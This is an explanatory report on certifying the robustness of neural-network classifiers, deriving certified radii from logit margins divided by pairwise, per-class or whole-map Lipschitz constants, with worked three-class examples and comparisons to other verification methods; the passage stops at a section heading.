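# Certified robustness radii from Lipschitz bounds and logit margins

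## What a certified radius claims and what it is computed from

A certified robustness radius is a distance around an input within which a classifier's predicted class provably stays the same. One way to compute it is to divide the winning class's lead at that input by a limit on how fast the lead can shrink as the input moves. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant.

Researchers began to want such distances after seeing how easily a trained neural network can be misled. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and ran an optimizer to find a very small change to the pixels that would produce a different label. They succeeded on every image they tried, both handwritten digits and photographs, with changes that people can hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise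 does far less harm. In their digit experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, made the digits almost unreadable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe these changes as small but intentionally worst-case, and add that the network's wrong answers often come with high confidence.

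Many proposed defences worked against the attacks known at the time but failed against better ones. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern through the decade that followed. Even adversarial training, which fits the network to perturbed examples, comes with no guarantee, because researchers can only test it against attacks they know. A certificate covers every change to the input up to the stated size, whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty sensor.

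### Logits, margins and norms

A classifier takes an input x with d coordinates (for an image, the pixel values) and computes one score for each of K classes. These scores are the logits, and F denotes the whole map from input to logits. The predicted class c is the one with the largest logit. Its lead over another class j is the margin

M_j(x) = F_c(x) − F_j(x).

Suppose the logits are 6.0 for "cat", 4.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "ship". The prediction is "cat", with a margin of 1.5 over "dog", the runner-up, and 5.0 over "ship". The prediction stays "cat" as long as both margins stay above zero.

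A large margin is not by itself evidence of robustness. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the margins by 100 but leaves the prediction at every input unchanged. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. In an ordinary network (a ResNet-56), the margin at the image was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, in which by design the logit vector never moves farther than the input does, had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

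Such distances depend on a choice of norm, that is, of how to measure the size of a change. Take the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) to an input with three coordinates:

- The L1 norm adds the absolute values: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value: 0.4.

A guarantee at radius 0.45 therefore covers this δ under the L-infinity norm but not under the L2 norm. In two dimensions, the region within a fixed distance of a point is a diamond for L1, a disc for L2 and a square for L-infinity. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) note in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the smallest adversarial changes in L-infinity tend to alter every coordinate slightly, while those in L1 are sparse and in the extreme case alter only one.

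### Lipschitz constants and gradients

Let g be a function that returns one number, such as a logit or the difference of two logits. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of g if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

If 3 satisfies this condition, so does 5. Every number above the smallest Lipschitz constant is also a Lipschitz constant, and the method relies on being able to use any of them.

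The smallest constant has a direct link to the gradient, the vector of the function's slopes along each coordinate. Hein and Andriushchenko follow g along the straight line from x to x + δ. The total change in g is the integral, along that line, of the inner product between the gradient and δ. Hölder's inequality bounds each inner product:

|⟨∇g, δ⟩| ≤ ‖∇g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1. The smallest Lipschitz constant is the largest size the gradient reaches anywhere, measured in the dual norm. This rule also holds for piecewise smooth functions, so it applies despite the sharp corners that ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) put into a network.

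A linear function shows why the gradient should be measured in the dual norm. The gradient of g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ is (2, −1, 2) everywhere, with L2 norm 3 and L1 norm 5. An L2 step of length 0.1 can change g by at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. An L-infinity step of 0.1 can shift all three coordinates by 0.1 at once, each in the direction that raises g, which raises it by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The constant is larger for L-infinity because an L-infinity step can move the input farther than an L2 step of the same size.

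Three kinds of Lipschitz constant can be used for a classifier. The pairwise constant L_cj applies to the difference F_c − F_j, so it directly bounds how fast the margin can change. The per-class constant L_j applies to the logit F_j. The whole-map constant L applies to the full logit vector and satisfies ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂, with the L2 norm on both sides unless the text names another.

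Notation varies between papers. Hein and Andriushchenko write K for the number of classes, d for the number of inputs and c for the predicted class, as this report does. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) uses K for the Lipschitz constant, so its "K-Lipschitz" means "L-Lipschitz" in other papers. Szegedy and colleagues use K for the number of layers. Some papers also compute the margin for the true class and others for the predicted class, and the two margins have opposite signs whenever the classifier is wrong.

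### Multiplying the layers

The simplest upper bound on the whole-map constant comes from treating the network one layer at a time, as Szegedy and colleagues already did in 2013. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b and applies ReLU. Adding b moves both of two inputs equally, so it has no effect on the distance between them. ReLU never increases that distance. This leaves W, and the most by which W can stretch the L2 length of any vector is its largest singular value, known as the spectral norm ‖W‖. The layer's constant is therefore at most ‖W‖. If the first layer has spectral norm 2 and the second has 3, an input change of length 0.1 grows to at most 0.2 and then to at most 0.6. For the whole network,

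L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_m‖,

where m is the number of layers. Convolutional layers fit the same scheme, because a convolution is also a matrix multiplication, with a matrix of a special form. Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformer models, does not fit. Its sensitivity grows with the size of its input, and both Brau and colleagues and Luo and colleagues point out that no finite constant holds for it over all inputs.

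Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and got 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. The product of these bounds is about 793,000. With a constant that large, the bound allows an input change of length 0.001 to move the logit vector by as much as 793, so it rules out almost nothing.

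It also doesn't prove that AlexNet is fragile. The product assumes that the change leaving each layer points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and in practice the directions seldom line up so badly. Luo and colleagues cite a result of Virmaux and Scaman that if the relevant directions in successive layers were independent and random, the product would be too large by a factor of roughly π for every layer after the first. For eight layers that comes to about 3,000. The directions in a trained network are not independent, so this figure only illustrates the possible scale of the overestimate. Finding the smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network, and practitioners use upper bounds of varying quality.

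An upper bound that is too large makes the certified radius smaller, but the certificate remains valid. Suppose a margin is 2 and its smallest Lipschitz constant is 4, which gives a radius of 0.5. Using an upper bound of 8 gives 0.25, a weaker claim that is still true. Using 2, which is below the smallest constant, gives 1.0, but the prediction may change at any distance from 0.5 onwards. Szegedy and colleagues write that small upper bounds guarantee that adversarial examples cannot occur nearby, while large ones do not imply that any exist.

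The largest gradient norm found by sampling thousands of points near the input can't certify a radius, because the steepest point may lie between the samples. CLEVER, a method that extrapolates from such samples using extreme value statistics, often gives realistic estimates of local steepness, but Luo and colleagues don't consider it a formal certificate. Software that underestimates a spectral norm can also make the Lipschitz bound too low, and that error is harder to notice.

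### Stable, correct, or merely not yet attacked

To certify a radius r(x) is to claim that every input within that distance of x receives the same prediction as x. A certifier is sound if this claim is always true. A sound certifier may still return a tiny radius for a very robust input if its Lipschitz bound is loose.

A certified radius guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a photograph of a truck "ship" and r(x) is 0.3, it will also label every input within that radius "ship". Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which no current method has.

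Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs for which the network's prediction matches the true label and the certified radius is at least ε. Some papers call it verified robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 8,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and 6,000 of those have a radius of at least ε. Another 900 images also have a radius of at least ε but are misclassified, so they don't count, and certified accuracy at ε is 60%.

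Suppose a strong attack changes the prediction on 1,200 of the 8,000 correct images with perturbations no larger than ε. The other 6,800 survive, and a paper might report a "robust accuracy" of 68%. But 800 of the survivors have no certificate. Some may be safe, and others may fall to the next attack, since finding the nearest adversarial example is a hard optimization problem and an attack can fail even when there is one within ε. The true share of images that are both correct and stable is therefore between 60% and 68%. In general, an attack gives an upper limit on a network's robustness and a certificate gives a lower one (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

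### Cost and guarantee compared with other methods

Lipschitz bounds are one of several ways to obtain a certificate. Exact verification encodes the network as a system of constraints and searches it exhaustively. Bound propagation passes a region of inputs through the network layer by layer and keeps an outer bound on the values it can reach. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote.

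| Method | Work for one input | What a positive result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | Exponential in the worst case; minutes for some specially trained networks | No change within ε; a negative result means an adversarial example exists |
| Bound propagation | From about one evaluation of the network (intervals) to hours or days (linear programming) | No change within ε; a negative result leaves the matter open |
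| Randomized smoothing | Many evaluations on noisy copies | No change in the majority vote within the radius, with a chosen probability such as 99.9% |
| Lipschitz bound and margins | One evaluation, once the constant is known | No change within the computed radius |

The running times come from a survey by Li and colleagues, which covers verifiers up to about 2022. By then, exact verification could handle around 100,000 neurons in networks trained to be easy to verify and around 10,000 in others. Linear programming is among the tighter forms of bound propagation, but it usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact verification does. Both methods give a yes-or-no result for a fixed ε, so finding a radius takes repeated runs.

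Randomized smoothing can be applied to almost any network, but its guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the underlying network. It too rests on a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues recall that averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ makes a suitably transformed class probability change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, whatever the original network. The method is computationally demanding because those probabilities must be estimated by sampling.

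A Lipschitz certificate needs no sampling or solver, since the margins come directly from the logits the network computes for its prediction. For ordinary networks, though, Li and colleagues rank general Lipschitz bounds as the loosest of the deterministic methods, and a product of layer constants like AlexNet's shows why. The bounds can be tight for networks trained to keep the Lipschitz constant small, and in practice the method is mostly used with such networks.

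## Dividing each margin by its own constant

A prediction changes only when some other class catches up with the winner, so a certificate has to rule out each rival. Take an input x with predicted class c and pick one rival j. At x, the lead of c over j is the margin M_j(x). After a change δ to the input, the lead is F_c(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ), and the pairwise constant L_cj limits how far it can have moved:

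|[F_c(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ)] − M_j(x)| ≤ L_cj · ‖δ‖.

The lead may have grown or shrunk. Only a shrinking lead is dangerous, and the inequality puts a floor under it:

F_c(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ) ≥ M_j(x) − L_cj · ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < M_j(x) / L_cj, so class j cannot catch up within that distance. The same argument applies to every other rival, with its own margin and its own constant. Class c therefore stays ahead of all of them within the smallest of these distances:

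r(x) = min over j ≠ c of M_j(x) / L_cj.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give this proof in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and illustrate it by plotting the lead against the position of the input. Two straight lines with slopes L_cj and −L_cj cross at x to form a double cone, and the curve of the lead has to stay between them. The falling line reaches zero at a distance of M_j(x) / L_cj from x, so the curve cannot reach zero any closer to x.

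The proof assumes nothing about the network beyond the pairwise constants. It works in any norm, provided the constants and the radius use the same one. At a distance of exactly r(x), the lead may be zero, and the prediction then depends on how the software breaks ties. Weng and colleagues include that distance in their theorem, but it is safer to certify only distances strictly less than r(x).

### From logits to a radius

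For one input x, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network on x and find the class c with the largest logit. If two classes tie for the lead, the radius is 0.
2. Subtract each of the other logits from F_c(x). This gives K − 1 positive margins.
3. Look up the pairwise constant L_cj for each rival j.
4. Divide each margin by its constant. If a constant is 0, the lead over that class never changes, so leave the class out.
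5. Take the smallest quotient as r(x) and note which class produced it. That class is the binding class.

Only step 1 runs the network. If the pairwise constants hold over the whole input space, they depend on the weights and not on x, so they can be computed once after training and reused for every input. Swapping c and j only flips the sign of the logit difference, so each pair of classes needs one constant. Ten classes need 45 constants, and a thousand classes need 499,500.

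Sometimes the only question is whether a prediction is stable up to a fixed ε. In that case it is enough to check that

M_j(x) > L_cj · ε for every j ≠ c.

This check is equivalent to r(x) > ε, and it can stop at the first class that fails. An input that passes is certified. If an input fails, we usually still don't know whether it is robust, because the constants describe a worst case that may not occur near x. Storing r(x) is more convenient for reporting certified accuracy, since one pass over the test set then gives the accuracy for every ε.

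Weng and colleagues point out that each individual quotient, M_j(x) / L_cj, is a safe distance against an attack that targets class j. An engineer who worries about a stop sign being classified as a speed limit sign, but not about confusion between two speed limits, can check only the quotients for the dangerous classes.

### An example with three classes

A small linear classifier shows why the runner-up is not always the class to watch. It has two input coordinates and no bias, and its weight matrix has the rows (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 4). Its logits are

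F₁ = 3x₁, F₂ = 2x₁, F₃ = x₁ + 4x₂.

At x = (1, 0) the logits are 3, 2 and 1, so the classifier predicts class 1, with class 2 as the runner-up. The difference of two linear logits is also linear, and its gradient is the difference of their rows. The L2 pairwise constant is the length of that gradient.

| Rival | Margin | Difference of rows | L2 pairwise constant | Margin / constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
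| Class 2 (runner-up) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Class 3 (binding) | 2 | (2, −4) | √20 ≈ 4.47 | 0.447 |

The certified radius is 0.447, and class 3 sets it. The margin over class 3 is twice the margin over class 2, but it can shrink more than four times as fast. Each unit increase in x₂ adds 4 to the third logit and leaves the first two unchanged.

For ε = 0.4 the check succeeds, because 1 > 0.4 and 2 > 4.47 × 0.4 ≈ 1.79. For ε = 0.5 it fails on class 3, because 4.47 × 0.5 ≈ 2.24 exceeds 2. Someone who tested only the runner-up would have issued a certificate, because 1 > 0.5.

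That certificate would have been false. At the point (0.8, 0.4), which is 0.447 from x, the logits are 2.4, 1.6 and 2.4, so classes 1 and 3 tie. Slightly farther out, at (0.79, 0.42), class 3 leads class 1 by 2.47 to 2.37. On the straight path from x to the tie, class 3 overtakes class 2 a little over halfway. The runner-up at x may not be the runner-up at the decision boundary, so its margin alone is not enough to certify a radius.

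A class j binds ahead of the runner-up when its constant exceeds the runner-up's by a larger factor than its margin does. Here the constants differ by a factor of 4.47 and the margins by a factor of 2. If all the constants are equal, the runner-up always binds. The binding class also depends on the input. At (1, −1) the logits are 3, 2 and −3, and the margins are 1 and 6. With the same two constants, the ratios are 1 and 1.34, so class 2 binds.

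### Why linear classifiers lose nothing and networks do

In the example, the certified radius is also the true distance to the nearest change of prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko note that this holds for every linear classifier. With F_j(x) = ⟨w_j, x⟩, the formula becomes

r(x) = min over j ≠ c of ⟨w_c − w_j, x⟩ / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q,

where q denotes the dual norm. For L2, the shortest change that produces a tie with the binding class runs straight against the vector w = w_c − w_j, and it equals −(M_j(x) / ‖w‖²) · w. In the example this is −(2/20) · (2, −4) = (−0.2, 0.4), which leads from (1, 0) to the tie at (0.8, 0.4). Biases make no difference to the argument, because they alter the margins but not the slopes.

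The result assumes that every point in the plane is a possible input. Pixel values usually have to lie between 0 and 1, and the nearest tie may fall outside that range. At x = (1, 1), for instance, the same classifier predicts class 3 with a certified radius of 0.447, but the nearest tie is at (1.2, 0.6). The nearest tie within the unit square is at (1, 0.5), which is 0.5 away, so the certified radius is still valid but slightly smaller than it could be. Hein and Andriushchenko derive a refined version of the result for inputs restricted to such a box.

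With nonlinear networks, the formula usually gives less than the true distance even if every pairwise constant is the smallest possible one. Write g for the difference F_c − F_j, and let δ be a change that brings class j level with c. The lead has to fall from M_j(x) to zero along the path from x to x + δ. In the L2 norm, the argument of Hein and Andriushchenko then gives

M_j(x) = −∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt ≤ ‖δ‖ · ∫₀¹ ‖∇g(x + tδ)‖ dt ≤ ‖δ‖ · L_cj.

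For a linear classifier and the best choice of δ, both inequalities are equalities. A network can lose something at each of them.

The last inequality replaces the average slope along the path with the steepest slope anywhere. In a one-dimensional example, the lead is 2 at x = 0. It falls by 1 per unit as x increases to 1.5 and by 4 per unit after that, so it reaches zero at x = 1.625. The steep stretch makes the pairwise constant 4, so the certified radius is only 2/4 = 0.5. The constant would still be 4 if the steep stretch lay in a region that the path never enters.

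The other inequality treats the path as if it always ran in the steepest direction. Suppose the lead is g(x) = max(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂) and the path starts at (0, 0), where the lead is 1. Away from the line where the two terms are equal, the gradient is either (−1, 0) or (0, −1). Its length is always 1, so the slope doesn't vary, and the certified radius is 1. Moving along one coordinate lowers one term but leaves the other at 1, so the lead stays at 1. It reaches zero only when both coordinates have reached 1, and the nearest such point is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. On the straight path to that point, the lead falls by only 0.71 per unit.

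Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (*Lipschitz-Margin Training*, 2018) estimated how much such losses matter in a small convolutional network. They divided margins by the largest slope they could find near each input and compared the result with the smallest adversarial change the DeepFool attack found. In an ordinarily trained network, the attack needed a change about 1.8 times as large as the quotient. In a network trained on adversarial examples, the factor was more than 2.4. These figures are rough because the search can miss the steepest slope and the attack can miss the nearest adversarial example.

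A loose Lipschitz constant reduced the certified radius far more. For the ordinary network, the upper bound that Tsuzuku and colleagues proved was about 40 times the largest slope they found. Most of the gap between the certified radius and the size of successful attacks therefore came from the loose constant, not from the formula.

### Only the ratio matters

If every logit in the three-class example grows by a factor of 100, the logits at (1, 0) become 300, 200 and 100. The margins become 100 and 200, and the pairwise constants 100 and 447. The ratios are still 1 and 0.447. For any positive factor a,

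(a · M_j(x)) / (a · L_cj) = M_j(x) / L_cj,

so the radius doesn't change, just as the predictions don't. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect either, since the number cancels in every difference.

Scaling the logits changes a classifier's probabilities. Softmax, the usual way to convert logits to probabilities, gives class 1 a probability of about 67% when the logits are 3, 2 and 1, and practically 100% when they are 300, 200 and 100. The boundary is 0.447 away in both cases, so a confident prediction is not necessarily robust.

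A small Lipschitz constant, like a large margin, is not evidence of robustness by itself. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all the logits of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decision boundary, its accuracy or its vulnerability to adversarial examples. For example, dividing AlexNet's logits by 793,000, the product of its layer bounds, would make it 1-Lipschitz, but its margins would shrink by the same factor and its certified radii would be as tiny as before. A 1-Lipschitz network is useful when training has given it sizeable margins despite the limit on its slope.

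The ratio also explains the difference between the two networks that Brau and colleagues compared on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, or by roughly 146 per unit on average. Any valid L2 constant for that margin must be at least this large, so no certificate for the ResNet on this image could exceed 0.07. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, so its margin can shrink by at most √2 ≈ 1.41 per unit. Its certified radius of about 0.24 therefore corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. That margin is a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but the radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails. The comparison understates the difference, because the ResNet's prediction changes at 0.07, while 0.24 is only a guaranteed minimum for the other network. However, a single image is little evidence of how large the difference is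 on average.

Ordinary training tends to produce this combination of large margins and large constants. The standard loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the logits of correctly classified examples grow, so a network can reduce it by scaling up its logits. Béthune and colleagues prove that, in a two-class problem, driving this loss to zero forces the Lipschitz constant of an unconstrained network to grow without limit. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) saw a similar pattern in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, which studies generalization to new data rather than adversarial examples. The Lipschitz constant kept growing during training after the gap between training and test error had levelled off. The constant divided by the margin fell instead, and they too needed this ratio to interpret either number.

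### How researchers arrived at the formula

Szegedy and colleagues published layer bounds in 2013 that supply the denominator of the radius, but their claim about what small bounds guarantee omits the margin. Without the margin, the claim cannot be converted into a distance, because rescaling the last layer can make the bound arbitrarily small.

In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko derived a certified radius by dividing the margin at an input by a Lipschitz constant for the difference of two logits, which they called the cross-Lipschitz constant, and taking the minimum over all rival classes. The constants hold within a ball around the input, so the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius. They worked out such constants for kernel methods (classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples) and for networks with one hidden layer. More layers were possible in principle, but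 the amount of computation grew rapidly because the calculation had to follow almost every path through the network separately.

Weng and colleagues simplified the proof and extended the result from smooth functions to ReLU networks of any depth. For large image classifiers, however, they used CLEVER's estimates instead of proven constants. In their own results for Inception-v3 with one choice of target class, the CLEVER score for 25% of the images was larger than an adversarial change that an attack had already found, so those scores were not true lower bounds. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains how such errors can arise when the gradients at the sampled points do not reflect how sharply the network can change nearby.

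Tsuzuku and colleagues went back to multiplying layer bounds and combined the product with margins. They improved the bounds for convolutional and pooling layers and added one for batch normalization, a rescaling step that earlier work had ignored. One version of their certificate uses a single constant for the whole logit vector. Their experiments used the other version, which treats the last layer separately to give each pair of classes its own constant.

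For the small network with ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012 in the L2 norm, which covers a change of one brightness level, out of 255, in about nine pixels. The authors also certified a 16-layer residual network that they had trained for larger radii, on photographs of house numbers. To their knowledge, it was the largest network anyone had tried to certify. More than half of the test images had a radius above 0.029.

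## What is lost by bounding logits separately or all together

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairwise constants L_cj, but only 1,000 per-class constants L_c and one whole-map constant L. Many certificates therefore divide the margin by L_c + L_j or √2 · L instead of L_cj. Both choices keep the certificate valid, but they can shrink the radius by an arbitrarily large factor or leave it unchanged, depending mainly on how much the logits rise and fall together.

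### Two substitutes for the pairwise constant

Suppose the input moves by δ, which changes F_c by a and F_j by b. The lead of c over j then changes by a − b. With separate bounds on the two logits, the triangle inequality gives

|a − b| ≤ |a| + |b| ≤ (L_c + L_j) · ‖δ‖.

This bound allows for the winning logit falling at its maximum rate while the rival rises at its own. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add an output to the classifier equal to the largest value of F_j(x) + (L_c + L_j) · ε among the rivals. If this output exceeds F_c(x), the network does not certify its prediction. They call the assumption behind adding L_c and L_j conservative, and in an appendix they replace the sum with a single Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two logits.

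For the whole-map constant, the useful identity is

(a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²).

Dropping the term (a + b)² and taking square roots gives

|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

Both arguments show that the substitute, L_c + L_j or √2 · L, is itself a Lipschitz constant of F_c − F_j, so the smallest valid L_cj never exceeds either one. Computed upper bounds may not follow this order, because a crude bound on L_cj can be larger than a careful bound on L_c + L_j. Both bounds are valid, so it is best to use the smaller one.

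Neither substitute is always better than the other. No logit can change by more than the whole vector does, so the smallest valid L_c and L_j are each at most L, and their sum is at most 2L. The whole-map constant can therefore improve on separate bounds by at most a factor of √2. It can also be arbitrarily worse, because one steep logit raises L for every pair of classes, including pairs that don't involve that logit.

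In the three-class example, the per-class constants are the lengths of the weight vectors (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 4), which are 3, 2 and 4.12. The largest singular value of the weight matrix, L, is 4.37, so √2 · L is 6.18. At x = (1, 0), class 1 has a margin of 1 over class 2 and a margin of 2 over class 3.

| Denominator | Value for class 2 | Value for class 3 | Ratio for class 2 | Ratio for class 3 | Radius |
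|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_cj | 1 | 4.47 | 1 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| L_c + L_j | 5 | 7.12 | 0.200 | 0.281 | 0.200 |
| √2 · L | 6.18 | 6.18 | 0.162 | 0.323 | 0.162 |

The pairwise radius is the true distance to the boundary, so the substitutes understate that distance by factors of 2.2 and 2.8. They also make class 2, the runner-up, the binding class instead of class 3. Neither substitute accounts for the fact that logits 1 and 2 both depend only on x₁ and rise together.

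With a whole-map constant, every rival has the same denominator, so the runner-up's margin is the only one needed.

### The factor for other output norms

The √2 comes from measuring changes of the logit vector in the L2 norm. If a network instead satisfies ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖_s ≤ L · ‖δ‖ for some other output norm s, Hölder's inequality gives the corresponding factor. The change in the lead is the inner product of F(x + δ) − F(x) with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. In the norm dual to s, that vector has length 2^(1−1/s), so the denominator is

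2^(1−1/s) · L.

The factor is 1 for s = 1, √2 for s = 2 and 2 for s = ∞. It is the most that the winner's lead over a rival can shrink when the logit vector moves a distance of 1. In the L1 norm, the changes in the two logits add up to at most 1, so the lead can shrink by at most 1. In the L2 norm, the lead shrinks most when the winner falls by about 0.71 and the rival rises by about 0.71, a total of about 1.41. In the L-infinity norm, each logit can move by the full 1, so the lead can shrink by 2.

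A smaller factor doesn't necessarily mean a larger radius, because L also depends on the output norm. The numbers below are for the three-class example with L2 changes to the input.

| Output norm | L | Factor | Denominator | Radius at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7.21 | 1 | 7.21 | 0.139 |
| L2 | 4.37 | 1.41 | 6.18 | 0.162 |
| L-infinity | 4.12 | 2 | 8.25 | 0.121 |

For the L-infinity output norm, L is the largest per-class constant. The denominator 2L therefore uses the steepest logit's constant for both classes, so it is at least L_c + L_j.

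Papers write this factor in forms that look different. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) states a condition for robustness at a fixed ε. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) puts a constant c in the numerator of the radius. Two recent surveys put the factor in the denominator, and one of them uses the dual exponent q.

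| Source | Printed form | Value for p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Haque and colleagues | 2^((p−1)/p) · L · ε < margin | √2 · L · ε < margin |
| Zhang and colleagues | radius = (c/L) · margin, with c = 2^(1/p)/2 | c = 1/√2 |
| Luo and colleagues | radius = margin / (2^(1−1/p) · L) | margin / (√2 · L) |
| Brau and colleagues | radius = margin / (2^(1/q) · L) | margin / (√2 · L) |

All four statements are equivalent, since (p − 1)/p = 1 − 1/p = 1/q and 1/c = 2^(1−1/p). They use the same exponent p for the input and output norms, which can hide that only the output norm determines the factor. For example, a constant that bounds the L2 change in the logits under L-infinity changes to the input still needs the factor √2.

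Li, Haque and colleagues compute the margin for the true class and set it to zero when the network is wrong, so a misclassified input receives no certificate even if its prediction is stable.

Zhang and colleagues also give a case in which the factor 2 loses nothing. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, so any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart in the L-infinity norm. They show that a classifier with constant 1 in that norm can fit any labelling of such data with a margin of 1 at every point, so the formula certifies a radius of 1/2. No classifier that fits the data could have a larger radius at both of two points with different labels, because the regions around them would overlap.

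### Logits that point in similar directions

For linear logits, the loss depends on the angle between the weight vectors. Let w_c and w_j both have length a, with an angle θ between them. The two vectors and their difference form an isosceles triangle, and its third side gives the L2 pairwise constant:

L_cj = ‖w_c − w_j‖ = 2a · sin(θ/2).

Separate bounds give L_c + L_j = 2a whatever the angle, which is too large by a factor of 1/sin(θ/2).

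The whole-map constant does take the angle into account. If the classifier has only these two classes, the squared singular values of its weight matrix are a²(1 + cos θ) and a²(1 − cos θ), and L is the square root of the larger one. From 90° to 180°, √2 · L equals 2a · sin(θ/2), which is exact. Below 90°, it equals 2a · cos(θ/2), which is too large by a factor of 1/tan(θ/2).

| Angle θ | L_cj | Factor lost with L_c + L_j | Factor lost with √2 · L, two classes |
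|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 2a | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 1.41a | 1.41 | 1 |
| 60° | a | 2 | 1.73 |
| 30° | 0.52a | 3.86 | 3.73 |
| 10° | 0.17a | 11.5 | 11.4 |

As the angle shrinks, both factors grow without limit. The two logits become nearly the same function, so their difference hardly changes with the input, but each logit stays as steep as before.

Adding more classes leaves L_c + L_j unchanged and can increase L but never decrease it. If the weight vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles, the matrix's spectral norm L stays at 1. The difference between any two weight vectors then has length √2, so the denominator √2 · L is exact for every pair, while separate bounds give a denominator of 2.

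At the other extreme, suppose all K logits have the same weight vector of length a and differ only in their biases. The margins don't depend on the input, so every pairwise constant is 0 and the prediction is the same everywhere. Separate bounds still give 2a. The whole-map constant L is √K · a, because K equal changes add up in the L2 norm, so the bound √2 · L is √(2K) · a, or about 45a for a thousand classes.

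Adding 10x₁ to each logit in the three-class example causes a less extreme version of this problem. The margins and the decision boundary stay the same at every input. The pairwise constants still give a radius of 0.447, but the radius from separate bounds falls from 0.200 to 0.040, and the one from √2 · L falls from 0.162 to 0.034.

### Subtracting the mean logit

Subtracting the mean of the K logits, F̄(x), from each logit F_k(x) removes the movement they share. The mean cancels in every difference between logits, so the margins, predictions and softmax probabilities stay the same, but the whole-map constant usually falls.

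If the network's last layer is linear, this only requires subtracting the average weight row from every row of the last matrix and the average bias from every bias. In the three-class example, the average row is (2, 4/3), and subtracting it leaves the rows (1, −4/3), (0, −4/3) and (−1, 8/3). The largest singular value drops from 4.37 to 3.50, √2 · L drops to 4.95, and the radius at (1, 0) rises from 0.162 to 0.202. If we first add 10x₁ to every logit, subtracting the average row removes that term, and the radius is again 0.202.

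Subtracting the mean logit from every logit never increases the whole-map constant in the L2 norm. Suppose the logits change by a₁, …, a_K between two inputs. Subtracting a function that changes by h from every logit leaves a change with squared length Σ(a_k − h)², which is smallest when h is the mean of the a_k. The mean logit changes by exactly this amount, so subtracting any other function from all the logits cannot give a smaller constant.

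With two classes, the centred logits are (F₁ − F₂)/2 and its negative, and √2 · L equals the pairwise constant. This is why Brau and colleagues need no √2 when they describe a binary classifier by the single score F₁ − F₂. The two quantities are also equal for any number of linear logits if the weight vectors all have the same length and every pair is at the same angle. In the three-class example the lengths and angles differ, so the two methods still give different values, 0.202 and 0.447.

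Centring affects separate bounds less predictably. In the example, it changes the per-class constants to 1.67, 1.33 and 2.85 and raises the radius from 0.200 to 0.333. But if two logits are constant and a third is steep, the difference between the constant logits can't change, and their separate bounds correctly add up to 0. After centring, both logits vary with the steep one, so their bounds add up to a positive number.

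Subtracting the winning logit F_c instead of the mean would make the winner's constant 0 and each rival's constant L_cj, which gives the pairwise method again. An advantage of subtracting the mean is that the same subtraction works for every possible winner.

### How large the differences were in trained networks

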